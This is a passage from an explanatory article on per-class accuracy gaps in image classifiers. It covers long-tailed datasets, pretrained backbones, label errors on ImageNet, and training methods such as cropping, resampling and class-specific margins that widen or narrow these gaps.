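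Both corrections raise accuracy on rare classes but lower it somewhat on common ones. In the ImageNet-LT experiments by Zhu and colleagues, retraining the classifier raised few-shot accuracy from 8.8% to 27.0% and lowered many-shot accuracy from 66.0% to 61.9%. Rescaling the weights instead raised few-shot accuracy to 31.4% and lowered many-shot accuracy to 60.2%. Overall accuracy rose from 44.9% to 49.5% with retraining and to 49.9% with rescaling.

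In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, imbalance lowered a standard network's score by 11.0 points, measured against the balanced subset. Decoupled training recovered 3.5 of those points, or about a third, without new images, by changing only how the network uses its features. This fits the bird experiment, in which competition also did less harm than scarcity. The comparison is loose because a retrained classifier still has only a few examples of each rare class and may not remove all the competition.

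More elaborate methods recover more of the lost accuracy. The best one in the same survey, SADE, combines several classifiers that each specialise in a different class distribution. It scored 58.8% on ImageNet-LT, above the 57.8% of a standard network trained on balanced data. But SADE reached 63.2% when trained on the balanced data, so imbalance lowered its accuracy by 4.4 points.

Gains like these also depend on how well researchers tune the network they start from. In *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing*, Alshammari, Wang and colleagues (2022) first adjusted only the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 100. This raised overall accuracy from 38.4% to 46.1%, higher than many specialised methods achieved. But accuracy rose by 12.9 points on the classes with many training images and by only 0.7 on those with few,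 which widened the gap between them.

Alshammari and colleagues then retrained the classifier, giving rare classes more influence and limiting the size of the classifier's weights. Few-shot accuracy rose from 12.2% to 32.6%, and overall accuracy reached 53.4%. They tuned their settings on the same images they used to measure accuracy, a common practice with this dataset, so the figures are probably a little too high.

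How much a correction achieves also depends on the dataset. On the naturally long-tailed iNaturalist 2018, Zhu and colleagues measured 75.3% accuracy on many-shot classes and 60.0% on few-shot classes after standard training. With a tuned correction for class priors, accuracy was 70.7% and 70.1%, which almost closed the gap between the groups, although individual species within a group can still differ.

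They also used a dataset of objects cropped from photographs, in which the largest class has 50,550 training images and the smallest has one. The same kind of correction raised few-shot accuracy on this dataset only from 0.3% to 3.3%.

### Networks pretrained on other images

By 2026, better training methods had narrowed the gap on ImageNet-LT, even without outside images. The method with the best overall result that Zhu and colleagues report combines contrastive learning with a tuned correction for class priors. Its accuracy was 65.3% on many-shot classes and 41.3% on few-shot classes, a gap of 24 points instead of 57.

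Pretrained backbones have narrowed the gap between many-shot and few-shot classes much further. *Calibrating Biased Distribution in VFM-derived Latent Space via Cross-Domain Geometric Consistency* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Without any training on ImageNet-LT, CLIP classified images by comparing them with the class names, and scored 67.7% on many-shot classes and 66.4% on few-shot classes.

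A strong backbone does not by itself protect a model from unequal class counts. CLIP initially performed almost equally well on many-shot and few-shot classes. Training an ordinary classifier on its features with the long-tailed ImageNet-LT raised many-shot accuracy to 84.5% but lowered few-shot accuracy to 35.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 67.0% to 64.6%.

Ma and colleagues reduce the gap by adding random variation to the features of rare classes. They take the directions and sizes of this variation from a similar class with many images, which makes up for some of the variety the rare class lacks. They also sample rare classes more often during training. Combined with BALLAD, an earlier method for adapting pretrained models to long-tailed data, their approach reached 80.5% on many-shot classes and 74.6% on few-shot classes, a gap of about six points.

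| Training on ImageNet-LT | Results from | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Zhu and colleagues | 66.0% | 38.1% | 8.8% | 44.9% |
| Retrained classifier | Zhu and colleagues | 61.9% | 45.9% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Contrastive learning and tuned correction | Zhu and colleagues | 65.3% | 55.4% | 41.3% | 57.3% |
| None (CLIP with class names) | Ma and colleagues | 67.7% | 66.5% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
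| CLIP with ordinary classifier | Ma and colleagues | 84.5% | 56.8% | 35.7% | 64.6% |
| DINOv2 with ordinary classifier | Ma and colleagues | 80.2% | 68.4% | 52.6% | 70.3% |
| DINOv2 with added variation | Ma and colleagues | 80.3% | 75.2% | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| BALLAD with added variation | Ma and colleagues | 80.5% | 77.8% | 74.6% | 78.5% |

The results with pretrained backbones are weaker evidence about class counts than the earlier experiments, because the backbones had already been trained on other images. A class with five labelled images in ImageNet-LT may have appeared many times in the web images that CLIP was trained on.

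A model can be about equally accurate on classes with many and few training images and still have low accuracy overall. On Places-LT, a long-tailed dataset of 365 kinds of scene, the best method that Ma and colleagues tested scored 51.0% on many-shot, 52.6% on medium-shot and 51.2% on few-shot classes, so it still mislabelled almost half of the test images.

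## Accuracy gaps between classes in models trained on balanced data

Networks trained on equal numbers of images per class still recognise some classes much better than others. *Classes Are Not Equal* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of these gaps. (This is a different Cui from the one behind CIFAR-LT.) The researchers used eight datasets that they describe as balanced: CIFAR-100, ImageNet, five collections of closely related things such as pet breeds or aircraft models, and the web images and texts behind CLIP. Some of these are not strictly balanced. Flowers102, for example, has between 40 and 258 images per class.

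### How wide the gaps are

Cui and colleagues ranked the classes by a reference model's accuracy and divided the ranking into thirds, which they call easy, medium and hard. The reference model for ImageNet was ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. For CIFAR-100 it was WideResNet-34-10, which has fewer but wider layers, and for CLIP it was the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

| Model | Tested on | Easy | Medium | Hard | Best class | Worst class |
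|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 93.1% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 100% | 16% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 94.1% | 82.6% | 61.5% | 100% | 16% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 95.4% | 86.6% | 68.9% | 100% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 81.4% | 68.5% | 98% | 51% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.2% | 83.2% | 70.1% | 98% | 57% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 84.3% | 61.8% | 33.4% | 100% | 0% |
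| CLIP ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 83.6% | 63.1% | 40.3% | 100% | 0% |

The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 33.7 points more accurate on the easiest third of classes than on the hardest third. It recognised all 50 "ostrich" images in the validation set but only 8 of the 50 "screen" images. ViT-B, a vision transformer, was more accurate on every third and had a smaller gap of 26.5 points, but its accuracy on its worst class was only 20%. On CIFAR-100, where every class has exactly 500 training images, the gap was still 21 or 22 points, so ImageNet's slight imbalance cannot explain such gaps in general.

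Worst-class accuracy was very low on some of the smaller datasets. On FGVCAircraft, which has 100 images of each aircraft model, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 91.2% on its best class and 9.0% on its worst. Pretraining it on ImageNet raised these scores to 100% and 39.3%. Pretraining also raised ResNet-50's worst-class accuracy on pets, cars and flowers, so a general shortage of images probably explains part of those gaps. The exception was Food101, which has the most training images per class of the five datasets (750). Its worst-class accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.4%.

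CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion can classify pictures without training on the benchmark. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023) reports that CLIP scored 64.06% on ImageNet overall but 0% on ten classes. Researchers classify a picture with Stable Diffusion by testing which class name best helps it remove noise added to the picture. The supplement to *Classes Are Not Equal* reports that Stable Diffusion's accuracy ranged from 11% to 99% across the classes of CIFAR-100 and from 33% to 100% across pet breeds.

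These results are weak evidence about the training claim, because neither model learned from equal numbers of images of each benchmark class. Some of CLIP's zero scores may also come from the class names. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the class "sorrel", a word for both a colour of horse and a plant. OpenCLIP recognised 0% of the images under that name and 98% when the class was renamed "common sorrel horse".

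Pukowski and Osmani found similar gaps when they trained five ResNet-18 networks on each of the balanced CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, recall was 89% for cats, compared with an average of 95% over all classes. On CIFAR-100, recall was 95% for "motorcycle" and 51% for "boy".

*Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) tested seven variants of a method that trains each layer on its own objective, without passing an error signal back through the whole network. On CIFAR-10, all seven were least accurate on cats (74.5% to 80.2%), which they mostly confused with dogs. All seven were more than 94% accurate on ships, trucks and automobiles.

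On ImageNet, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy gaps of 32 to 38 percentage points between the easy and hard thirds of the classes in five networks with different architectures or pretraining. Three of these researchers also worked on *Classes Are Not Equal*, so this is not a fully independent check.

Gaps between classes also appear outside object recognition. *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* reports that they are widespread in models that locate objects within a picture. *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (2025) shows unequal training loss for the positive and negative cases of a balanced medical dataset, though its example uses a single set of starting weights.

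The same classes tend to be hard for different networks. This suggests that the difficulty comes largely from the images and labels, although the exact ranking of ImageNet classes varies between encoders.

### How much of the gap is chance

ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so luck affects every per-class score. If a model recognises images of a class with probability p, its measured accuracy typically deviates from p by

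√( p(1 − p) / 50 )

which is 5.9 percentage points when p is 0.78, about ResNet-50's overall accuracy. Sorting classes by such scores exaggerates the gap, because lucky classes end up in the easy third and unlucky ones in the hard third.

If every ImageNet class had a true accuracy of 78%, the top and bottom thirds of classes by measured accuracy would still differ by about 13 points by chance, and the worst of the 1,000 classes would score about 57%. The actual difference was 33.7 points and the worst class scored 16%, so chance alone cannot explain the gap, though it did enlarge it somewhat. If the true accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, the same thirds would differ by about 29 points on a new set of images.

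This calculation treats the 50 images as independent, which they sometimes are not. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, so a model's score on this class depends mostly on whether it recognises that building. CIFAR-10 is a better check because it has 1,000 test images per class. Its accuracy on cats is six points below the average, while chance typically shifts that accuracy by only about one point.

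### How much comes from faulty labels

A model can also score badly on a class because the labels are wrong or ambiguous. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but many pictures show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard and a monitor. ResNet-50's worst class, "screen", is hard to tell apart from the separate class "monitor".

Cui and colleagues therefore scored the model again with ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled validation set that accepts more than one answer for some pictures. The accuracy of the worst class rose from 16% to 45%, still 55 points below the best class. Some of the rise may come from more lenient scoring, since a model is more likely to be right when several answers count.

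Faulty labels are concentrated in certain classes. Kisel and colleagues asked an expert to check four classes from the weasel family. The labels were correct for 68% of the "mink" images, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret". Of the 50 images in the black-footed ferret class, 80% show domestic ferrets. Faulty labels can create weaknesses in a model and also hide them, because a model can score well on this class only by repeating the labeling mistake.

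Training and validation images of a class can differ too. The "canoe" images in the training set mainly show canoes, with some kayaks and other boats, while those in the validation set all show kayaks. A low score on this class could come from this mismatch rather than difficulty recognising canoes.

Kisel and colleagues list 151 classes that overlap with another class, have nearly the same meaning as one, or usually appear together with one. OpenCLIP scored 73.5% on these classes and 86.6% on the rest. Part of this difference arises because they started the list with classes on which another model had high error rates. The list is also too short to account for all of the roughly 333 classes in the hard third.

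Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) have since relabelled the entire validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including 3.8% of images that contain no object from any ImageNet class. A third of the images need more than one label. Yet the new labels raised the overall accuracy of models trained on ImageNet's labels by at most 1.2 points. The best one, EVA-02, rose from 91.33% to 91.38%.

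One likely reason is that these models learned from training labels with similar faults. On pictures with a single valid label, EVA-02 was right 97% of the time when the old and new labels agreed, but gave the corrected label only 36% of the time when they differed. Models that depend less on ImageNet's labels gain more from the corrections. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, 2026) relabelled 625 of the classes and found that accuracy rose by 6.0 points for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and fell by 0.1 for EVA-02. These are averages over many classes, so the score for a badly labelled class could change much more.

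### Whether the classifier or the features cause the gap

In long-tailed training, part of the accuracy gap between classes comes from the classifier, which gives common classes larger weights. If the classifier also caused part of the gap on balanced data, adjusting it would narrow the gap there too. Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet-LT with one trained on ImageNet to see whether their classifier weights showed the same pattern.

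Differences in the length of classes' weight vectors did not explain the accuracy gap on ImageNet, where the lengths were about equal even though accuracy varied widely between classes. On the imbalanced ImageNet-LT, classes with more training images tended to have longer weight vectors and higher accuracy.

Cui and colleagues next looked at the angles between the classes' weight vectors. For each class, they averaged the cosine of its angle with the weights of all the classes, so a low average means that the class is well separated from the others. Most hard classes were better separated than easy classes, although hard classes might be expected to be crowded together. They suggest that training pushes the weights of two similar-looking classes apart, which does not help if the network's features for their images still overlap.

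Two further tests bypass the learned classifier altogether:

- Cui and colleagues discarded the classifier and gave each test image the most common label among the 20 training images with the most similar features.
- They trained networks whose classifier weights were fixed from the start in the symmetrical arrangement of neural collapse.

Large accuracy gaps between classes remained in both tests, so unequal classifier weights cannot be the main cause. The network's features do not separate the hard classes well enough. The tests do not show why, but faulty labels are one possible reason. If "screen" and "monitor" contain the same kinds of picture, no features can separate them.

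### Why over-prediction can mean high or low accuracy

On ImageNet-LT, models over-predict the head classes, which have high accuracy. On ImageNet, Cui and colleagues found that models over-predict the hard classes, which have low accuracy. They explain the difference with an identity that follows from the standard training loss.

For every image i, the model assigns a probability p_i(c) to class c. Let T_c be the sum of these probabilities over the images that belong to class c, and F_c the sum over all other images. T_c is the true-positive mass and F_c the false-positive mass, which Cui and colleagues call prediction bias. The derivative of the loss on image i with respect to the score of class c is

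p_i(c) − y_i(c)

where y_i(c) is 1 if the image belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. When training has converged, these derivatives add up to zero over the training set. (Strictly, this requires the classifier to have a freely adjustable constant for each class.) The probabilities assigned to class c must then add up to its number of training images, n_c:

F_c + T_c = n_c

For example, two balanced classes might have 1,300 images each. If the model gives the correct class an average probability of 0.95 on images from the easy class, T_c is 1,235 and F_c is 65 for that class. If the average is 0.6 for the hard class, T_c is 780 and F_c is 520. When classes have equal counts, a class with more false-positive mass must have less true-positive mass.

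This link is weaker when classes have different numbers of images. A head class with 1,280 images could have a false-positive mass of 200 while its own images still receive an average probability of 0.84 for that class. A tail class with five images has a total mass of only five, so its false-positive mass cannot exceed five. Head classes can therefore have both the most false-positive mass and the highest accuracy.

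Testing on balanced data strengthens the effect, because the identity holds only for the training set. In the earlier example, where class A was 100 times as common as class B, the most accurate rule for the training data would answer "A" about 190 times on a test set with 100 images of each class. The class prior increases both correct and incorrect answers of "A". A model trained on equal counts has no class prior that favors one class over another.

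The two kinds of error also affect different images. On ImageNet-LT, predictions were biased towards the head classes for images from head, medium and tail classes alike. On ImageNet, predictions showed little bias for images from easy classes, but those for images from hard classes were strongly biased towards other hard classes, so hard classes are confused mainly with one another.

Cui and colleagues conclude that hard classes have low accuracy because false positives overwhelm their learning. The identity does not establish this. It means that the total probability a balanced class wrongly receives from other classes' images equals the total its own images wrongly assign to other classes, as one would expect if two classes simply overlap. At convergence, the upward and downward effects on each class's score cancel for both easy and hard classes.

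The identity also applies to the model's probabilities, not to the labels it chooses. With two equally common classes, the average probability of the correct answer must be the same for both, but the error rates can still differ. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the most accurate rule mislabelled the wider class about three times as often as the narrower one. When a network fits nearly all its training images, as networks often do on CIFAR, the false-positive mass on those images is close to zero for every class, so something else must explain the gap on test images.

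### Varied classes and the geometry of their features

Hard classes may contain more varied pictures. Cui and colleagues found that the features of hard classes vary more than those of easy ones, in line with the spectral imbalance that Kaushik and colleagues describe. Ostriches, macaws and trilobites, all easy classes, usually appear in simple scenes. Velvet appears as bags, people's clothes and pet clothes, so it overlaps with other classes. When every class has the same number of images, a varied class has fewer examples of each kind of picture, which Cui and colleagues call data diversity imbalance.

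"Velvet" was already among the hardest ImageNet classes a decade earlier, when Russakovsky and colleagues recorded the best accuracy that any contest entry had achieved on each class. It was 100% on 121 classes and as low as 59% on the hardest, which also included "hook", "water bottle" and "restaurant". The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses, so these figures are higher than modern ones based on a single guess.

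Ma's 2023 study of class geometry looks beyond the amount of variation to its shape. Ma treats the features of a class as a cloud of points lying near a curved surface, and measures two properties of it. One is how well the cloud is separated from the others:

separation of class i = (volume of all classes − volume of all classes except i) / volume of class i

Here volume is a logarithmic measure of how widely the features spread. If a class lies entirely within the space that other classes occupy, adding it barely changes the total volume, so its separation is low. The other property is curvature, estimated by fitting a curved surface to each point and its 40 nearest neighbours, then averaging the results.

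Ma trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a balanced set of clothing pictures. During training, the classes moved apart and their surfaces became flatter. Accuracy became less closely linked to separation and more closely linked to curvature, with more curved classes doing worse. Ma concludes that standard training deals with poor separation but leaves unequal curvature, which contributes to accuracy gaps between classes.

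However, each dataset has only ten classes, so each correlation is based on ten points. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Other researchers have linked accuracy to volume and to intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a class's features vary. These properties overlap, and a class with more varied pictures could score high on several of them.

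As with spectral imbalance, the direction of causation is unclear. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tracked the spread of features while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The difference in spread between easy and hard classes widened steadily, so training adds to it. A stronger test would make the photographs of one class more varied without changing its labels or number of images.

### Whether a gap due to difficulty is bias

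Researchers disagree about what to call these gaps. Ma counts a model as biased if its performance differs between classes, whatever the reason. Pukowski and Osmani call the differences class bias and attribute them to "hardness imbalance", the uneven distribution of learning difficulty. Cui and colleagues call them unfairness and treat each class as a group in order to apply equalized odds, a group-fairness test. The largest difference in miss rates between classes for ResNet-50 is 0.84, equivalent to the gap between 100% and 16% accuracy.

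A practical argument for this use of the word is that someone who relies on a model to recognise a particular object is no better off if the model fails because the object is hard to recognise. Difficulty also depends partly on how people defined the classes. ImageNet's organisers divided dogs into many breeds, which make up more than a tenth of the dataset, but put every use of velvet into one class. Merging "laptop" and "notebook", which are now near-synonyms, would stop confusion between them from counting as an error, without changing any photographs.

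ViT-B scored 9.5 points higher than ResNet-50 on the hard third of ImageNet, so at least some of ResNet-50's errors there were avoidable and came from the model or its training.

The case against calling the gap bias is that some classes overlap more than others. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, equalizing the error rates lowered overall accuracy. If every difference in accuracy is bias, even the best possible classifier is biased. In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues reported a wide range of accuracies across classes and described the classes only as easy or hard.

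A compromise would be to call an accuracy gap "bias" only when a model falls further below the best achievable accuracy on one class than on another. This standard is hard to apply because nobody knows the best achievable accuracy for each ImageNet class. Until someone can estimate it, "class gap" is the safer term because it describes the measurement without implying a cause.

Whatever word is used for these gaps, they contradict the claim that training on equal numbers of images per class leads to equal accuracy. The choice of word matters more when deciding what to do about a gap. Clearer class definitions would help with "screen", while "velvet" may need more varied photographs. Some confusion between cats and dogs in 32-by-32-pixel images may be impossible to remove.

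## Training methods that widen or narrow the gaps on balanced data

Two networks trained on the same balanced photographs can have different accuracy gaps between classes if their training methods differ. Several common methods raise average accuracy but lower accuracy on some classes. Others help hard classes more than easy ones, and one of these deliberately makes the class counts unequal.

### Random cropping and the classes it harms

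Data augmentation alters training images at random, for example by flipping or cropping them, so that a network sees more variety. On ImageNet, developers commonly cut out a random part of each picture, enlarge it and keep the original label. The usual setting allows crops as small as 8% of the picture.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with minimum crop sizes from 100% (no cropping) down to 8%, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Average accuracy rose as the minimum size fell, but accuracy dropped from 62% to 40% on "academic gown" and from 68% to 46% on "barn spider".

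They also tested each class separately and, at the 99% confidence level, found evidence that cropping did not help on 2.6% of the classes. If cropping had no effect on any class, chance would produce about 1%, so chance does not explain all of these cases.

With the usual setting, a network scored 77.1% overall. Averaging each class's accuracy under its best setting gives 79.4%, which no single network reached. The 79.4% figure is slightly too high because the same images were used to choose the settings and to measure accuracy.

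Balestriero and colleagues attribute the harm to the fact that cropping can remove the object the label refers to. In their tests on cropped images, six pretrained networks could still recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, but their accuracy on others began to fall when about half was left. Cropping can therefore leave some classes with fewer useful images than others, even if the dataset has the same number of labelled images for each class.

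The effect can carry over to other datasets. Balestriero and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet with different crop settings, kept their features fixed and trained a linear classifier on 10,000 iNaturalist classes. Adding cropping to the ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%. This is one class out of 10,000, so it doesn't show how common such large drops are.

### Ambiguous labels and confusion between classes

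Much of the apparent harm from strong cropping comes from ImageNet's labels. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) repeated the cropping experiment and scored the networks with both the original labels and ImageNet-ReaL, which accepts several answers for some pictures. On the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most under the original labels, average accuracy fell by 5 points with those labels but by only 1 point with ReaL.

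In their networks, for example, stronger cropping lowered accuracy on the "barn spider" class from 63% to 47% when measured against the original labels. Measured against the ReaL labels, accuracy was highest under the strongest cropping, because the networks had mostly switched to another answer that annotators also accept.

Some harm remains after this correction. Accuracy fell by more than 4 points on 83 classes with the original labels, and on 37 with ReaL. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions behind the largest drops into four types, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable:

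- About 53% involve similar but distinct things, such as frying pans and woks.
- About 21% involve things that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards.
- About 16% involve classes with nearly the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".
- About 10% involve unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows.

Accepting several labels as correct resolves most of the confusion between near-synonyms, but classifying a frying pan as a wok is a real mistake.

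Cropping encourages such mistakes by making pictures from different classes look alike. A small crop from a picture of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". The network then learns to label pictures in the "wheel" class as "car".

This would explain why an obvious remedy fails. Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the harmed classes, but accuracy on those classes still fell. Leaving the wheel pictures whole does not help if close-ups of wheels still appear under "car". Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder cropping on the classes that had gained the most false positives, such as "car" in this example. They compared the policies on ResNet-50:

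| Cropping policy | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops down to 8% for every class | 53.9% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| Crops down to 60% for every class | 59.1% | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| No random crops for harmed classes | 43.0% | 77.9% | 76.1% |
| Milder crops for 50 classes with more false positives | 56.3% | 77.8% | 76.7% |

Milder cropping on 50 selected classes recovered almost half of the 5.2 points of accuracy that the harmed classes lose between the 60% and 8% settings, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Kirichenko and colleagues selected these classes using the same validation images on which they measured accuracy, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new images.

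ImageNet's slight imbalance may add to the harm. In the training set, 104 classes have fewer images than the rest, and Kirichenko and colleagues found 21% of these smaller classes among the most affected. The most affected classes make up at most a tenth of all classes, so the smaller classes appear among them at least twice as often as expected by chance.

### Weight decay, adversarial training, privacy and pruning

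Weight decay, the penalty that keeps a network's weights small, also affects classes unequally, even though it does not alter the images. At the 95% confidence level, Balestriero and colleagues found evidence that it did not help on 30% of ImageNet's classes with the network ResNet-50 and on 79% with ConvNeXt-Tiny. A penalty that fails to help most classes is probably too strong for the network, so the ConvNeXt-Tiny result is weaker evidence of unequal effects. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, also lowered accuracy on some classes. Their explanation is that such methods limit how complex a function the network can learn, and the best limit differs between classes.

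Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small changes an attacker makes to an image to fool it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work on unequal accuracy across classes in balanced data deals mainly with such attacks. They adapted CSR, a method for evening out class accuracy under attack, to ordinary images. It raised accuracy on the hardest third of classes by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on ImageNet, so a method that narrows gaps under attack may do little for gaps on ordinary images.

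Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a model about a single training example. The usual method caps each example's influence on training and adds random noise. Earlier research suggested that this widens accuracy gaps between groups of people. But in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained networks on chest X-rays and found that the gaps between patients grouped by age, sex and race were similar with and without differential privacy.

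These results compare groups of patients, so they are only indirect evidence about object classes. On ImageNet, one of the private networks scored 88.5%, 1.4 points lower than without privacy, but an overall score cannot show which classes lost accuracy.

Pruning removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Hooker and colleagues found that the images pruning affects most tend to have the wrong label, show several objects or require fine distinctions. The classes that cropping harms have similar problems.

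### Giving hard classes more weight or more images

Methods for long-tailed data give rare classes more influence, and developers can try the same with hard classes. Cui and colleagues adapted two corrections for unequal class counts, including logit adjustment. They replaced each class's image count with the average probability that a network assigned to the correct answer on that class's validation images, so that training treats a hard class as if it were rare.

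On ImageNet, this kind of logit adjustment raised accuracy by 2.0 points on the hard third but lowered it by 1.4 on the easy third and 1.3 on the medium third. Overall accuracy fell from 77.8% to 77.6%. In the worked example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, moving the threshold likewise helped one class and hurt the other.

Pukowski and Osmani change the training images as well. Their method, hardness-based resampling, gives hard classes more images and easy classes fewer, so it deliberately breaks the balance of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It has three steps:

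1. Estimate how hard each image is. They measure how far the score of the correct class is above the highest other score, and average this lead over all passes through the data and over ten networks. A small lead means a hard image.
2. Set a target size for each class in proportion to the average hardness of its images.
3. Remove the easiest images from easy classes and add images to hard ones.

A multiplier, α, controls how unequal the classes become:

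new count = old count + α × (target count − old count)

For example, a CIFAR-10 class that is 20% harder than average gets 6,000 images if α is 1 and 8,000 if α is 3.

Pukowski and Osmani compared several sources of extra images. On the full datasets, copying images of the hard classes or interpolating between them usually changed the class gap little. Adding images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, narrowed it more, especially when the researchers selected the hardest generated images. On CIFAR-10, resampling with these selected images reduced the difference in average recall between easy and hard classes from 0.043 to 0.029. On CIFAR-100, the difference started at 0.165 and fell to 0.138. Average recall over all classes mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

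Generated images work better than copied ones, even though both make the hard classes larger, so class counts alone cannot explain the difference. Copies give a class more influence during training but no new information. The extra influence helps in long-tailed data, where it offsets a low class prior, but classes in a balanced dataset have no such low prior. Generated images can add variety that the original photographs lack.

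Copying narrowed the recall gap significantly in one setting, where Pukowski and Osmani had first removed between a third and three-quarters of CIFAR-100's training images. Adding back removed photographs instead worked almost twice as well, reducing the gap by about 0.04. Generated images reduced the gap by less than this on the full dataset, which suggests that they do not yet help as much as new photographs.

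The method narrowed the gaps in recall but widened the gaps in precision, which is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. A network that has seen more cats answers "cat" more often, so it finds more cats but also calls more dogs cats. Classes with low recall already tended to have low precision, with a correlation of 0.94 on CIFAR-10. Making the classes too unequal also hurt overall performance, which dropped significantly on CIFAR-100 with α at 3, although the recall gap narrowed further.

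### Larger margins for classes with varied features

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues leave the images and their counts alone and change the training loss. The margin of an image is the lead of the correct class's score over the highest other score. Their method asks for larger margins on classes with more varied features, because these tend to have lower accuracy. For an image of class y, the loss is

ln( 1 + Σ e^((s_j − s_y) / γ_y) )

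where s_y is the score of the correct class, the sum covers every other class j, and γ_y sets the margin for class y. If γ is 1 for every class, this is ordinary cross-entropy. If γ is 2, the correct class needs twice the lead to make the loss equally low.

To choose the margins, they derive an upper bound on the error rate. It has one main term for the training loss and another that is proportional to

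√( Σ (m_k² + v_k) / γ_k² )

Larger margins shrink this term but make the training loss harder to reduce. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues therefore fix the average margin and work out how to divide it between classes. The term is smallest when the margin γ_k of each class k is proportional to the cube root of m_k² + v_k, where m_k is the length of the class's mean feature vector and v_k is the average squared distance of its features from that mean. A class for which this sum is eight times as large gets twice the margin.

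A second loss term pulls the features of two images of the same class together when they are further apart than is typical for the dataset. This mainly affects classes with widely spread features.

The bound helps in setting margins but guarantees little. With CIFAR-100's 100 classes and 50,000 training images, it exceeds 100% for any network that fits its training data, so it rules out no error rate. Spread also has only a modest effect on the margins. The typical spread of an ImageNet class is about a third of the length of its mean, and doubling the spread would make the margin only about 9% larger.

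The experiments support the method better than the bound does. On CIFAR-100, the method raised a 32-layer network's accuracy from 56.7% to 61.9% on the hard third and from 84.5% to 85.9% on the easy third. None of the 13 other methods that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tried raised accuracy on the hard third by more than 1.0 point. Giving every class the same larger margin did not help, but class-specific margins without the second loss term raised accuracy on the hard third by 3.7 points.

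They report results for individual classes on CIFAR-10, using only 10% of the training images because networks trained on all of them leave little room for improvement. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 71.6% on cats and from 70.1% to 78.3% on birds, but only from 91.4% to 92.1% on automobiles. The gap between the best and worst classes fell from 28.9 to 20.5 percentage points.

The gains would probably be smaller on the full dataset. With ordinary training on a tenth of the data, cats scored 15 points below the average. In Pukowski and Osmani's networks, which were trained on all the data, the gap was 6 points. The networks differed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the total number of images affects the class gap even when every class has the same number.

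### Stronger augmentation and pretraining

Cui and colleagues found that several methods for raising overall accuracy also narrow the class gap. Three are forms of augmentation. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and AutoAugment applies alterations that an algorithm chose based on data. They also tested masked pretraining, in which a network first learns to fill in hidden parts of images. The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy.

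| Method | Dataset and network | Results from | Easy third | Hard third | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting by logit adjustment | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Cui and colleagues | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| All three augmentations | ImageNet, ViT-B | Cui and colleagues | +1.4 | +4.7 | +2.8 |
| Masked pretraining | ImageNet, ViT-B | Cui and colleagues | +1.1 | +4.1 | +2.5 |
| AutoAugment | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | Cui and colleagues | −0.5 | +2.6 | +0.8 |
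| Mixup | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | Cui and colleagues | −0.9 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| CutMix | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | Cui and colleagues | 0.0 | +3.8 | +1.9 |
| Class-specific margins | CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | Zhu, Zhao and colleagues | +1.4 | +5.2 | +3.0 |
| Class-specific margins | ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | Zhu, Zhao and colleagues | +0.4 | +3.2 | +1.7 |

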